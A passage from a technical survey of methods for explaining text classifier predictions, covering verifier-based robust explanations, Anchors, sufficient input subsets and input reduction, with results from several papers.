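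With robustness, the problem is *Σ₂ᴾ-complete*, which computer scientists widely believe is harder. Even checking a proposed explanation is difficult, because the checker has to confirm that no allowed change to the other words changes the prediction. Problems in Σ₂ᴾ have the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", like looking for a chess move that wins whatever the opponent does. If the problem is as hard as believed, even a verifier that answered instantly would not make it easy, because an algorithm would still have to search through the subsets.

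The problem is *NP^PP-hard* when an explanation must reach a required precision, meaning the share of random replacements that keep the prediction. To check a proposed explanation, we have to count those replacements, which is probably much harder than finding a single counterexample.

These results assume that every word has the same cost. Allowing costs to differ between words can't make the general problem easier, because equal costs are a special case.

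Finding an explanation close to the shortest length is also hard. For an input with n features, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a robust explanation at most r times as long as the shortest is Σ₂ᴾ-hard, even when r is almost √n. For masking and precision, the same problem is NP-hard even when r is almost n. A factor that large guarantees almost nothing, because the whole text is at most n times as long as the shortest explanation, unless that explanation is empty.

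The theorems concern the worst case as inputs grow, so a particular 50-word review may still be easy. But they explain why the deletion algorithm has no guarantee on length. It needs only n calls to the verifier because it never searches through the subsets. Bassan and colleagues respond by training networks to output a short explanation along with each prediction, a method covered in a later section.

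More recent work confirms that explaining a single prediction is hard, but finds that explaining the classifier's general behaviour can be easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies sets of features that preserve the prediction with a required probability, either for one input or on average over many. For one input, it shows that approximating the shortest length to within any bound is infeasible, even under very simple assumptions. For the average over a fixed dataset, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an irreducible set and approximate the shortest one to within a constant factor, even for neural networks.

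The difference arises because fixing one more feature never lowers the average over many inputs, but it can lower the precision for a single input. This also means a single pass of the deletion algorithm isn't enough for precision, because a word it had to keep early on might become removable later. Robust explanations avoid this problem because they always stay robust when words are added.

The positive result is of little use for text. A text classifier's features are usually word positions, so an explanation for a whole dataset might be "the third and eighth words", which differ from review to review.

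### Finding a better order

Since the deletion algorithm doesn't guarantee a short explanation, researchers have since looked for ways of ordering the features that tend to produce one. *VeriX* (2022) uses a *sensitivity* order. It changes one feature at a time, for example by setting a pixel to zero, and measures how much the network's confidence in its prediction falls. The deletion algorithm then tests the least sensitive features first, so that it can free many of them before freeing any more could change the prediction.

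In the four-word review, the order from the smallest possible drop to the largest is *a*, *film*, *bad*, *not*, and testing the words in that order gives {not, bad}. But sensitivity can put features in a poor order, because it measures the effect of one particular change, which may be far from the worst one, and ignores how features interact.

The VeriX experiments all used images. On MNIST, with a network that had two hidden layers of ten units, the sensitivity order gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order, but took 175 seconds per image instead of 157. On traffic signs, with a small convolutional network, it reduced the size only from 384 to 357 pixels, and each explanation took about 14 minutes.

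*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also compares pixel orders on MNIST, with a larger network. The average explanation had 153 pixels with the sensitivity order, 176 when pixels were ordered by their SHAP importance scores, and 231 when the algorithm went through them in sequence. All three orders took between 90 and 98 seconds, so the sensitivity order gave shorter explanations with little or no extra running time.

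VeriX also returns the counterexample that forced it to keep each feature. For text, this could help to show why an explanation includes an odd word such as *and*. If the counterexample lies close to real words, the network probably has a weakness that a real sentence could trigger. Otherwise, the word may be included because the perturbation box is too loose.

### Larger networks

A better order doesn't make each call to the verifier faster, and calls can be very slow on large networks. One remedy is an *incomplete* verifier, which calculates approximate bounds on the network's output and sometimes returns "unknown". In that case, the deletion algorithm keeps the word, as it would after a counterexample. The explanation is still robust, but it may contain words that a complete verifier would have removed.

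On MNIST, an incomplete verifier shortened VeriX's running time from 175 to 106 seconds but lengthened the explanations from 181 to 331 pixels. It also made VeriX feasible on much larger networks, taking half an hour per prediction for an image network with about 51,000 ReLUs and under two and a half hours for one with about 106,000.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* shrinks the network instead. It merges units that behave similarly, and the smaller network outputs a range for each class that is certain to contain the original network's score. If the range for the predicted class stays above all the others, the original network must also predict that class.

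If the ranges overlap, the method runs the original network on the suspected counterexample. If the class changes, the feature has to stay. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the units and adds 10% each time, so it uses the full network only for the hardest decisions.

The experiments used image classifiers, including one for MNIST with seven hidden layers of 200 units. The average time per explanation fell from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds on small colour photographs, and from 23,504 to 10,235 seconds on traffic signs.

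With a limit of 100 seconds per MNIST image, the explanations averaged 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the ordinary deletion algorithm. The difference is due only to speed, because both methods free the same features if they have enough time and process the features in the same order.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees whole groups of features at once. But features that can each vary alone may flip the class together, as *not* and *film* do in the four-word review. FAME uses an incomplete verifier that replaces the network with a linear bound, in which the features' worst effects add up, much like the drops in the example. Any group whose total effect is smaller than the margin can therefore safely vary together.

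A bound that covers changes to every feature is usually very loose. FAME therefore calculates a bound that holds when at most m features change, and uses it to free a group of up to m features. It then recalculates the bound and looks for another group. Finally, it tests any remaining features individually.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX that also tests groups of features. FAME's own result may be reducible, because its verifier is incomplete, so they also tried finishing with VeriX+. The table gives the average explanation size and time for small image networks:

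| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (13.9 s) | 225 (8.8 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (56.7 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (7.4 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

FAME is clearly faster. Boumazouza and colleagues describe its reductions in size as consistent, but on the fully connected traffic sign network the explanations became about 6% longer. On the other three networks, FAME's explanations were shorter on average than VeriX+'s irreducible ones, even before the finishing step. This is possible because the two methods free features in different orders, which can produce quite different explanations.

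FAME also produced explanations for a *residual network*, in which some connections skip layers, trained on colour photographs of 1,024 pixels each. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on this network. A single round of FAME freed about five pixels, while repeated rounds freed an average of 476 and took an average of 32 minutes, leaving more than half the image in the explanation. The complete procedure adds final tests that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is 241, so the two averages probably come from different sets of images.

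Texts have far fewer features than images. A 50-word review needs at most 50 calls to the verifier, while an MNIST image can need 784, so freeing features in groups would save fewer calls on text. The main obstacle for text is that each call is difficult, because every free word lets a whole embedding of numbers vary.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* includes one experiment on text, which uses a classifier of medical questions. The explanations had 6.67 features on average and took 0.66 seconds to compute, compared with 0.71 seconds for the ordinary deletion algorithm. But the changes apply to an embedding of the whole question, so the features are apparently coordinates of that embedding, not words.

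### Transformers

Transformers such as BERT are harder to verify than the networks in the 2021 experiments because they use *self-attention*, which relates each word to the others. Self-attention multiplies numbers derived from one word by numbers derived from another, so if both words can vary, the verifier has to bound the product of two unknowns.

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their product can't exceed either one, so both are valid upper bounds. The smaller number is the tighter bound. For example, when x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the product is 0.09, which is close to y but far below x. An earlier verifier always used the same one of the two bounds, even when the other was tighter, and the errors accumulated from layer to layer.

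Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine both bounds by taking whichever is smaller. The resulting bound is tighter, but it has a crease where x equals y, which makes it awkward to carry through later layers. They rewrite it using a ReLU, which has the same kind of crease, so that they can apply existing techniques for bounding ReLUs.

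They tested ten sentiment classifiers, including versions of TinyBERT, a compressed form of BERT, on 140 verification tasks each. Their method gave more precise results than the earlier verifier on most tasks, in what they consider an acceptable amount of time. It is still incomplete, so it can fail to prove that a prediction holds even when it does.

In each task, a chosen set of words can vary within a distance ε while the rest stay fixed, which is the robustness test for an explanation made up of the fixed words. The deletion algorithm could therefore use this verifier unchanged to produce a robust, though possibly reducible, explanation of a transformer's prediction.

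Liu and colleagues don't take this step. They use the verifier to find the largest ε at which a prediction provably holds. The papers on VeriX, FAME and network shrinking don't report robust explanations for transformer text classifiers either. Short explanations would also be hard for such a verifier to prove. To show that five words of a 50-word review are enough, it would have to let the other 45 vary at once, and its bounds loosen as more of the text varies.

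## Anchors: short explanations that hold with high probability

Proving that an explanation is robust requires a verifier, and verifiers scale poorly to large transformers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed a test that only involves running the classifier, so it works for any architecture. The test repeatedly changes the words outside the explanation at random and accepts the explanation if the prediction almost always stays the same.

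Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation that passes this test an *anchor*. For the positive prediction on "This movie is not bad", the anchor is {not, bad}. For another review that the same classifier labelled negative, it is {not, good}. They compare anchors with importance scores, which can mislead here. A reader who sees that *not* had a positive influence on the first prediction may expect the same in the second review, where its influence was negative.

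### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues require a precision of at least 0.95, so up to one altered text in 20 may get a different class. The program estimates precision from a sample of altered texts, so it could accept an explanation whose true precision is below 0.95. They aim to keep the probability of this mistake to at most 0.05.

Many explanations can reach a precision of 0.95, including the whole text. Ribeiro and colleagues prefer the one with the highest *coverage*, the probability that a randomly altered text still contains all the anchor's words. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) instead defines coverage as the share of texts in a collection that contain the anchor. In its example, the anchor {great, not, bad, fine} for a restaurant review has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

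La Malfa and colleagues prove that adding words to an explanation never raises its coverage, because every text that contains the longer list also contains the shorter one. But a single rare word can have lower coverage than two common ones. Suppose *spellbinding* appears in 0.1% of reviews, *not* in 40% and *good* in 20%. If words occurred independently, {not, good} would have a coverage of 8%, 80 times that of {spellbinding}.

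Under the same assumption, maximising coverage is equivalent to minimising total cost when each word's cost is minus the logarithm of its frequency. With natural logarithms, *spellbinding* would have a cost of 6.9, while *not* and *good* would have a combined cost of 2.5.

Coverage can be slow to compute, and it requires a suitable collection of texts, which the user may not have. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the default implementation therefore looks for the shortest anchor with a precision of at least 0.95, instead of maximising coverage. This is a minimum-cost problem in which every word has the same cost and the explanation must meet a precision threshold rather than a robustness condition.

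### How the program alters a text

In the 2018 description, the program replaces a word outside the anchor with a random word of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar embeddings. The altered sentences keep their length and are more or less grammatical. Ribeiro and colleagues also applied this method to a network that answers questions about images. For a photograph of a dog, the network answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was *What*. The network also answered "dog" when three of the other words were replaced to give "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

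Lopardo and colleagues found that the official program, as of February 2023, didn't offer the 2018 paper's method for replacing words. By default it replaced words with the token "UNK", short for "unknown", though users could have BERT suggest replacements instead.

Lopardo and colleagues prove that the default sampling amounts to giving each word outside the explanation an independent 50% chance of being replaced by UNK. This applies separately to each occurrence of a repeated word.

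In "not a bad film", a total drop of 5 in the score changes the prediction. Suppose that replacing a word with UNK lowers the score by 3 for *not*, 1 for *a*, 2 for *bad* and 2 for *film*. These drops are no larger than the maximum drops within each word's perturbation set, which are 4, 1, 3 and 2, respectively.

To calculate the precision of {not}, we flip three coins for the other words, which gives eight equally likely results. The prediction changes only if all three words become UNK, because the drop is then 5 and otherwise at most 4. The precision is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, which is too low for an anchor. The same method gives the other values:

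| Words kept | Drop if all others become UNK | Precision | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 5 | 7/8 | no |
| bad | 6 | 3/4 | no |
| film | 6 | 3/4 | no |
| a | 7 | 5/8 | no |
| not, bad | 3 | 1 | yes |
| not, film | 3 | 1 | yes |
| not, a | 4 | 1 | no |
| bad, film | 4 | 1 | no |
| a, bad | 5 | 3/4 | no |
| a, film | 5 | 3/4 | no |

Four pairs tie as the shortest anchors, but only two are robust. With {bad, film} held fixed, replacing both *not* and *a* with UNK lowers the score by 4, while the worst values in their perturbation sets lower it by 5.

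If an explanation leaves out m words, there are 2ᵐ equally likely results, so its precision is a multiple of 1/2ᵐ. The highest precision below 1 is 15/16, or 0.9375, when four words are left out, and 31/32, or about 0.969, when five are. So under the default sampling, an anchor can have a precision below 1 only if it leaves out at least five words.

One possible exception is the text in which UNK replaces every left-out word. The masking test checks exactly this text if it uses the same token, but a typical Anchors sample changes only about half the left-out words. An explanation can therefore qualify as an anchor but fail the masking test.

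### The approximate search

A long text has far too many subsets to test, so the program builds anchors one word at a time:

1. Start with the empty explanation as the only candidate.
2. Extend each candidate in every possible way by one word.
3. Estimate the precision of the extended candidates and keep the ten best.
4. Record any candidate whose precision is above 0.95 with high confidence, then return to step 2.

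In the 2018 version, the search also drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than that of the best anchor found so far, because adding words can't raise a candidate's coverage. The search ends when no candidates remain.

Step 3 is a *multi-armed bandit* problem, like finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each candidate corresponds to a machine, and each altered text to a play that pays out if the prediction stays the same. The program keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it repeatedly samples altered texts for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and for whichever other candidate has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is at most 0.1 above the first's lower bound. It uses a similar method to find the ten best.

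For a 50-word text, the fifth round compares at most 460 of the 2.1 million possible groups of five words. Ribeiro and colleagues report that their anchors took between a few seconds and a few minutes to compute.

However, the result may not be the shortest anchor. If two words matter only in combination, both may rank outside the ten best on their own, so the search may never test the pair. The tolerance of 0.1 can also let a slightly worse candidate displace a better one.

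Some predictions have no short anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that gave one person a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000. Almost any change to the person's data altered the prediction, and the anchor contained nine of the 12 features. They suggest that importance scores may be more informative for predictions this close to the decision boundary.

### Which words does Anchors select?

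Lopardo and colleagues tested Anchors on classifiers simple enough that we know which words matter. To make proofs possible, they replaced the approximate search with an exhaustive one. It finds every explanation with a true precision of at least 0.95, keeps the shortest, and chooses the most precise of those, breaking ties at random. In their experiments, a version of this search that estimated precision from samples gave results very similar to those of the default program.

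The classifiers use *TF-IDF*, which represents a text by how often each vocabulary word appears, multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer words. This representation ignores word order, and replacing a word with UNK has the same effect as deleting it.

The exhaustive version never selects a word that the classifier ignores. The default program sometimes does.

Lopardo and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicts "positive" if a review contains both *very* and *good*. For "Food is very good!", the anchor is {very, good}, as we would hope. But if a review contains *very* several times and *good* once, and we keep only *good* fixed, the prediction changes only when every *very* becomes UNK. With four occurrences of *very*, the precision is 15/16, which is too low. With five, it is 31/32, which is high enough for {good} to be an anchor by itself.

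Adding a fifth *very* to the review therefore removes the word from the explanation, even though the classifier still requires it. Lopardo and colleagues ran the official program 100 times on each version of the review, and *very* usually disappeared from the explanation when it occurred five times. {good} would fail the masking test, because that test replaces every *very* at once.

The results for linear classifiers are more reassuring. A linear classifier multiplies each word's TF-IDF value by a coefficient and adds up the results. The exhaustive version ranks the words by coefficient times rarity weight and takes them from the top until the precision is high enough, leaving out words that count against the prediction. The proof replaces the exact precision with a normal approximation, which is accurate for texts with many different words.

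For neural networks, Lopardo and colleagues have experiments instead of a proof. Near a given text, a network behaves approximately like a linear classifier, so they replaced the coefficients with the slopes of the network's output with respect to each word's value. They then compared each anchor with the same number of words from the top of this ranking. Their measure of overlap is the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table gives the averages for all positive predictions, with those for predictions made with less than 75% confidence in brackets:

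| Classifier | Restaurant reviews | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic) | 0.69 (0.82) | 0.35 (0.80) | 0.32 (0.59) |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.50 (0.82) | 0.45 (0.68) |
| Network, 10 layers | 0.76 (0.83) | 0.56 (0.69) | 0.55 (0.81) |
| Network, 20 layers | 0.73 (no figure) | 0.60 (no figure) | 0.63 (0.74) |

An overlap of 0.5 means, for example, that two three-word lists share two words. The ranking is therefore a fair guide to the anchors of uncertain predictions but a poor one for many confident predictions. Lopardo and colleagues explain that changing a confident prediction usually requires removing many words, so many short explanations pass the test and the program picks one more or less at random. The choice of words in a confident prediction's anchor may mean very little.

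They suggest that users with access to a network's slopes could use the ranking itself as a faster explanation method. But all these networks received TF-IDF values, so the experiments don't show how well the ranking works for networks that process word embeddings in order.

### Testing anchors for robustness

La Malfa and colleagues used a verifier to check whether anchors for film reviews and tweets were robust. They generated the anchors by replacing words with a language model's suggestions rather than UNK tokens. For the perturbation sets, they used boxes around each word's 15 nearest neighbours for fully connected networks and 25 for convolutional ones.

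| Network | Dataset | Mean precision | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | SST | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | SST | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

The samples were probably small, because the percentages match small counts. With 40 texts per dataset, 12.5% would be five anchors and 7.5% would be three, while 5.4% fits two out of 37. The table also can't show which type of network has less robust anchors, because the test for convolutional networks used larger boxes and was therefore stricter.

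La Malfa and colleagues expected high-precision anchors to be fairly robust, because the boxes are small compared with the range of changes the language model can make. Few were, and there are two likely reasons.

Precision is an average, whereas robustness depends on the worst case. At a precision of 0.996, four altered texts in 1,000 get a different class, and one such text inside the boxes is enough to make an anchor fail. The sampling also rarely produces extreme changes. In the official program, coin flips decide which words to replace, even when BERT supplies the replacements. With 20 words outside the anchor, about one sample in a million would select all of them for replacement, while the verifier can vary all 20 at once.

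The other reason is that the boxes contain points that match no word, including most or all of their corners, and these points can't appear in the sample. If the network is roughly linear within the boxes, the worst case will be at or near the corners. An anchor could therefore hold for every real sentence and still fail the verifier's test.

Even the real words in a box may be rare in the sample. The embeddings were trained on sentiment, so a word's neighbours may share its sentiment without fitting its place in the sentence. A language model would rarely suggest such words.

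The experiment doesn't separate these causes. To separate them, one could take each anchor that failed and search for a combination of actual neighbouring words that changes the prediction. Finding one would show that real words are enough to break the anchor. If the search found none, the failure might be due to the box, although there are too many combinations to test them all. The results prove that an anchor with very high precision need not be robust over a box, but they don't show how many of these anchors a natural sentence could break.

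La Malfa and colleagues also point out that Anchors was not designed to guarantee robustness. It did well on precision, the standard it was designed to meet, averaging above 0.95 in all four cases.

### Repairing an anchor

La Malfa and colleagues repair anchors that aren't robust with an include constraint, which adds the fewest words needed to make them robust. They show three repaired anchors for film reviews, including "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected", but don't report the average number of words added.

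Repair narrows the search. If a 25-word text has a three-word anchor, only the other 22 words need to be considered, which leaves one-eighth as many subsets. Repair also preserves an explanation that the user may already have seen.

However, the repaired explanation can be longer than necessary. In the four-word review, {bad, film} has a precision of 1 but isn't robust. Adding either *not* or *a* makes it robust but brings it to three words. A search from scratch would find {not, bad} or {not, film}, with two words each. The repair can't produce either because it can't drop *film* or *bad*.

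But the repaired explanation is longer than a shortest robust explanation by at most the number of words in the anchor, which means at most two extra words for a two-word anchor. This is because adding all the words of a shortest robust explanation to the anchor gives a robust explanation, and the repaired explanation can't be longer than that.

Repairing an anchor may not be worthwhile for a confident prediction. If the program chose the anchor almost at random from many candidates, there is little reason to base the final explanation on it.

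### What is provable about small probabilistic explanations

A *probabilistic sufficient reason* is an explanation that reaches a required precision. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows how much shorter these explanations can be than ones with no exceptions.

In their example, a linear classifier has 1,000 yes-or-no features. It gives 1,000 points for a "yes" on the first feature and one point for a "yes" on each of the others, and it predicts class 1 if the total is at least 1,250. The input to be explained has "yes" for every feature. An explanation that guarantees this prediction must include the first feature and any 250 of the others. But if the explanation fixes only the first feature, and each of the others is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", about 500 of them will be "yes", well over the 250 needed. The first feature alone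 therefore has a precision above 0.999999. Accepting an error rate of less than one in a million shortens the explanation from 251 features to one.

The same effect makes the length sensitive to the required precision. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any increase in this precision, however small, there are linear classifiers whose shortest explanation grows by a factor of almost √n, where n is the number of features. Raising the required precision from 0.95 to 0.951 could therefore make an explanation many times longer, and there is no theoretical reason to choose 0.95 in particular.

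Subercaseaux and colleagues argue that most users care more about length than about tiny differences in precision. A rejected loan applicant, for instance, would hardly mind whether an explanation held for 95% or 94.9997% of similar applicants. They therefore allow the required precision to vary within a small range, and find an explanation in three steps:

1. Choose the required precision at random from the range.
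2. Rank the features by how strongly each one pushes towards the predicted class.
3. Use binary search to find how many features, taken from the top of the ranking, are needed to reach the required precision, which random samples estimate.

The random choice of threshold in step 1 matters because we can't reliably determine by sampling whether an explanation's precision reaches a threshold that is almost equal to it. A random threshold is unlikely to be that close.

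The user can set the probability that the algorithm returns a shortest explanation for the chosen threshold. Its running time grows polynomially, and Subercaseaux and colleagues describe linear models as the first class of models with such a result. But they call the algorithm computationally demanding for 500 features, a range of 0.1 on either side of the target and a 1% chance of failure. Their formula gives more than 100 million samples for each step of the binary search in that case.

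For a linear classifier and a text with no repeated words, the default sampling in Anchors is equivalent to making each free feature "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Taking words from the top of the ranking in step 2 is then exactly optimal, whereas Lopardo and colleagues had to use an approximation. The argument requires every free feature to have the same probability of being "yes", and Subercaseaux and colleagues leave the more general case open.

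Other classifiers are harder to explain, partly because keeping one more feature can lower the precision. In a five-feature example from Subercaseaux and colleagues, keeping the first feature gives a precision of 1/2, and keeping the second as well reduces it to 3/8. The second feature's value counts against the prediction, so the prediction is more likely to hold when that feature can change.

As a result, an explanation may become too imprecise if we remove any one word, yet remain precise enough if we remove two. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this can't happen for linear classifiers, provided that the free features vary independently. It can happen for *decision trees*, which classify an input by a series of simple questions. Finding an irreducible explanation of a tree's prediction is easy if the required precision is 1, but NP-hard if it can be lower.

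*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan et al.) proves that finding an irreducible explanation is also NP-hard for neural networks, even when the replacement values come from a fixed dataset. In that setting, the precision of any one explanation is easy to calculate, so the hard part is choosing among the subsets.

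## Explanations tested by masking the other words

Anchors has to run the classifier on many altered texts to judge one candidate explanation. The masking test needs only one run, which leaves time to try far more candidates, even for a large transformer. However, the result is hard to interpret, because people don't write texts that consist mostly of blanks.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, call an explanation that passes this test a *sufficient input subset*. The user sets a confidence threshold, and a subset passes if the network's output for the decision being explained still reaches that threshold when all other words are masked.

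The threshold can require more than keeping the predicted class. The classifier also assigns a class to a text made up entirely of blanks, so if only the class had to stay the same, the empty explanation would pass for every text of the same length in that class. A high threshold makes this less likely. If the all-blank text still reaches the threshold, the method returns no explanation.

To find a subset, Carter and colleagues use *backward selection*:

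1. Start with the whole text.
2. Try masking each remaining word on its own, and permanently mask the one whose absence lowers the output least.
3. Repeat step 2 until only blanks remain.
4. Put the words back in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold.

Suppose replacing a word in "not a bad film" with a blank lowers the score by the same amount as replacing it with the UNK token did in the previous section: 3 for *not*, 1 for *a*, 2 for *bad* and 2 for *film*. The full review scores 5, and we set the threshold at 1.

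| Words kept | Score | Word masked next |
|---|---|---|
| not, a, bad, film | 5 | a |
| not, bad, film | 4 | film (tied with *bad*) |
| not, bad | 2 | bad |
| not | 0 | not |
| (none) | −3 | |

Step 4 puts back *not*, which isn't enough, and then *bad*, which gives {not, bad} with a score of 2. If the threshold were 3, step 4 would have to put back *film* too, so requiring more confidence makes the explanation longer.

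Masking everything and then going back is useful because the output can fall below the threshold and later recover. Carter and colleagues show this for an image of a handwritten 9 with a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the first drop below 0.7 would have left a much larger set of pixels than the one they found, which gave an output of 0.704.

A text may contain several separate reasons for the same decision. After finding one subset, the algorithm permanently masks it and searches the remaining words for another, stopping when those words no longer reach the threshold. The subsets therefore never share a word, which keeps their number small but leaves out overlapping alternatives. In the four-word review, four pairs reach the threshold of 1, but the algorithm returns only {not, bad} because each of the other three contains *not* or *bad*.

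Finding one subset of a 50-word text takes 1,275 runs of the classifier, since there are 50 words to try in the first round, 49 in the second, and so on. The runs within a round don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do them at the same time.

### Why the result may not be the shortest

Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single word from the result puts the output below the threshold. The output was below the threshold before step 4 put back the last word. During the masking rounds, masking that word lowered the output least, so removing any other word instead would leave the output at least as low.

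As with precision, though, the result might still pass without two of its words. The search visits only one subset of each length, and the result is the smallest passing subset only among those. Once backward selection has masked a word, it tries no more subsets containing that word until the next search.

For a linear classifier, this does no harm, and the first subset is always a shortest one. For a network that mixes words, the first subset can be longer than necessary. Suppose that one gives "not a bad" a score of 4 when *film* is masked, higher than any other three words of the review. Backward selection then masks *film* first. If *not* and *bad* together score 3, but none of the three remaining words reaches the threshold of 1 alone, the result is {not, bad}. Yet the network might give *film* alone a score of 2, perhaps because it has a slight positive leaning that only *bad* usually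 overrides. {film} would then be the shortest explanation, but the search dropped it in the first round. A second search, with *not* and *bad* masked, might find it, so it can be worth checking all the subsets, not only the first.

An exact search would avoid this, but it is NP-complete, and Carter and colleagues consider it infeasible for complex functions with many inputs.

### Beer reviews

Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict beer reviewers' ratings of aroma, appearance and palate on a scale from 0 to 1. They explained aroma predictions of at least 0.85 or at most 0.45, using 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. Most reviews had one or two sufficient input subsets.

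They also ranked the words by three kinds of importance score, and for each ranking kept as many words from the top as were needed to reach the threshold. Every explanation in the table therefore passes the same test:

| How the words were ranked | Median share of the text kept | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking each word once | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
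| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Integrated gradients scores each word using the slopes of the network's output between a blank text and the real one. The second row is the most informative comparison because its method uses the same blank as backward selection but measures each word only once, with the rest of the text intact. Measuring again after every removal shortened the typical explanation by about a quarter.

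The sentences that people had marked often failed to preserve the network's prediction. For one review, the network predicted an aroma rating of 0.93 from the full text, but 0.30 lower from the marked sentences alone. When the marked sentences did preserve the prediction, sufficient input subsets tended to fall inside them (a correlation of 0.49). So the network often relied on different parts of the review than a person would. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that how well human-chosen words did on this kind of test didn't predict whether they would help a classifier perform better.

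Carter and colleagues also compared the LSTM with a convolutional network of similar accuracy. Subsets that were enough for one network typically weren't enough for the other. The convolutional network often needed only general praise such as *delicious* or *very nice*, while the LSTM's subsets more often combined several words about smell. The accuracy figures don't show this difference, which could help someone choose between the two networks.

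These results all depend on what replaces the masked words. Carter and colleagues used the average of all the word embeddings, and tested it by replacing 10,000 randomly chosen words one at a time. The average embedding changed the predicted rating about as little as a random word did, and less than a vector of zeros, a padding token or deleting the word. But each test altered only one word, whereas a typical explanation masks about 96% of the review, and the average embedding may not be as harmless when it replaces that many words.

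### When one meaningless word is enough

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that the shortest texts that keep a model's prediction the same can be strange. Their method, *input reduction*, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the prediction doesn't change. It deletes words instead of masking them, and tries several removal orders at once to find the shortest result.

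One network answered questions about a paragraph. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Input reduction cut the question to the single word *did*, and the network gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

They used three tasks: questions about paragraphs (SQuAD), questions about images (VQA), and SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Only the question or the second sentence was shortened, on average to between 1.5 and 2.3 words. Feng and colleagues then took 200 correctly classified examples per task and asked one group of crowd workers to solve the originals and another group to solve the shortened versions. They also retrained the networks to be uncertain about shortened inputs, and repeated the test:

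| Task | Human accuracy, original | Shortened | Shortened, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |

The networks' accuracy on the shortened inputs was 100% by design. People did much worse on these than on the full inputs, except for the "neither" pairs, where their accuracy was already low. When asked to choose between a shortened input and one with randomly deleted words, they split almost evenly.

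Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training doesn't teach a network to lower its confidence on fragments, so it remains confident about inputs that no longer support any answer. The retraining supports this explanation. It barely changed accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the average shortened question in SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words. One question that had been shortened to *did* was now shortened only to "spend Astor money on ?".

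However, an explanation that looks silly may still accurately describe how the network works. The paragraph or image stayed intact throughout, so the network may have made little use of the question. In another example, the question asked where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph also named the Panthers' practice site. Input reduction removed *Broncos* first, and the answer didn't change. The question was still nearly normal at that point, so this is real evidence about how the network handles the team's name. Asking about the Panthers could confirm it. The network's confidence after five more words were removed, on "did practice Super ?", is much weaker evidence about how it processes real questions.

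### Does the network know what a blank means?

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a more careful version of this objection. An input is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the network's training inputs. Earlier critics argued that when masking words lowers a network's confidence, we can't tell whether the cause is the missing information or the strangeness of the input. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained network there is no ambiguity, because replacing the words changed the output. They think the problem is that people take the explanation to mean something else.

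People expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its training data. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and then explain a prediction by replacing the word with MASK. The explanation depends on the network's output for MASK, but MASK never appeared in the sentiment data, so that output depends largely on things like the random numbers that training started from.

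To see how badly blanks disturb a network, they trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, ten times each on SNLI and on film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random in five different ways:

- replacing them with the MASK token
- stopping the network's self-attention from using them
- deleting them
- setting their embeddings to zero
- averaging the predictions over words suggested by a language model

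The first two lowered accuracy least. Zeros were up to 10 points worse than MASK for BERT on film reviews, and the language model's suggestions were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. The language model's result is surprising, since its texts should look the most natural, but the comparison wasn't equal. To save time, Hase and colleagues used only one random choice of words to remove for the language model, whereas they took a majority vote over ten for the other methods. A plausible replacement can also be evidence for the wrong class, which lowers accuracy even when the text looks natural.

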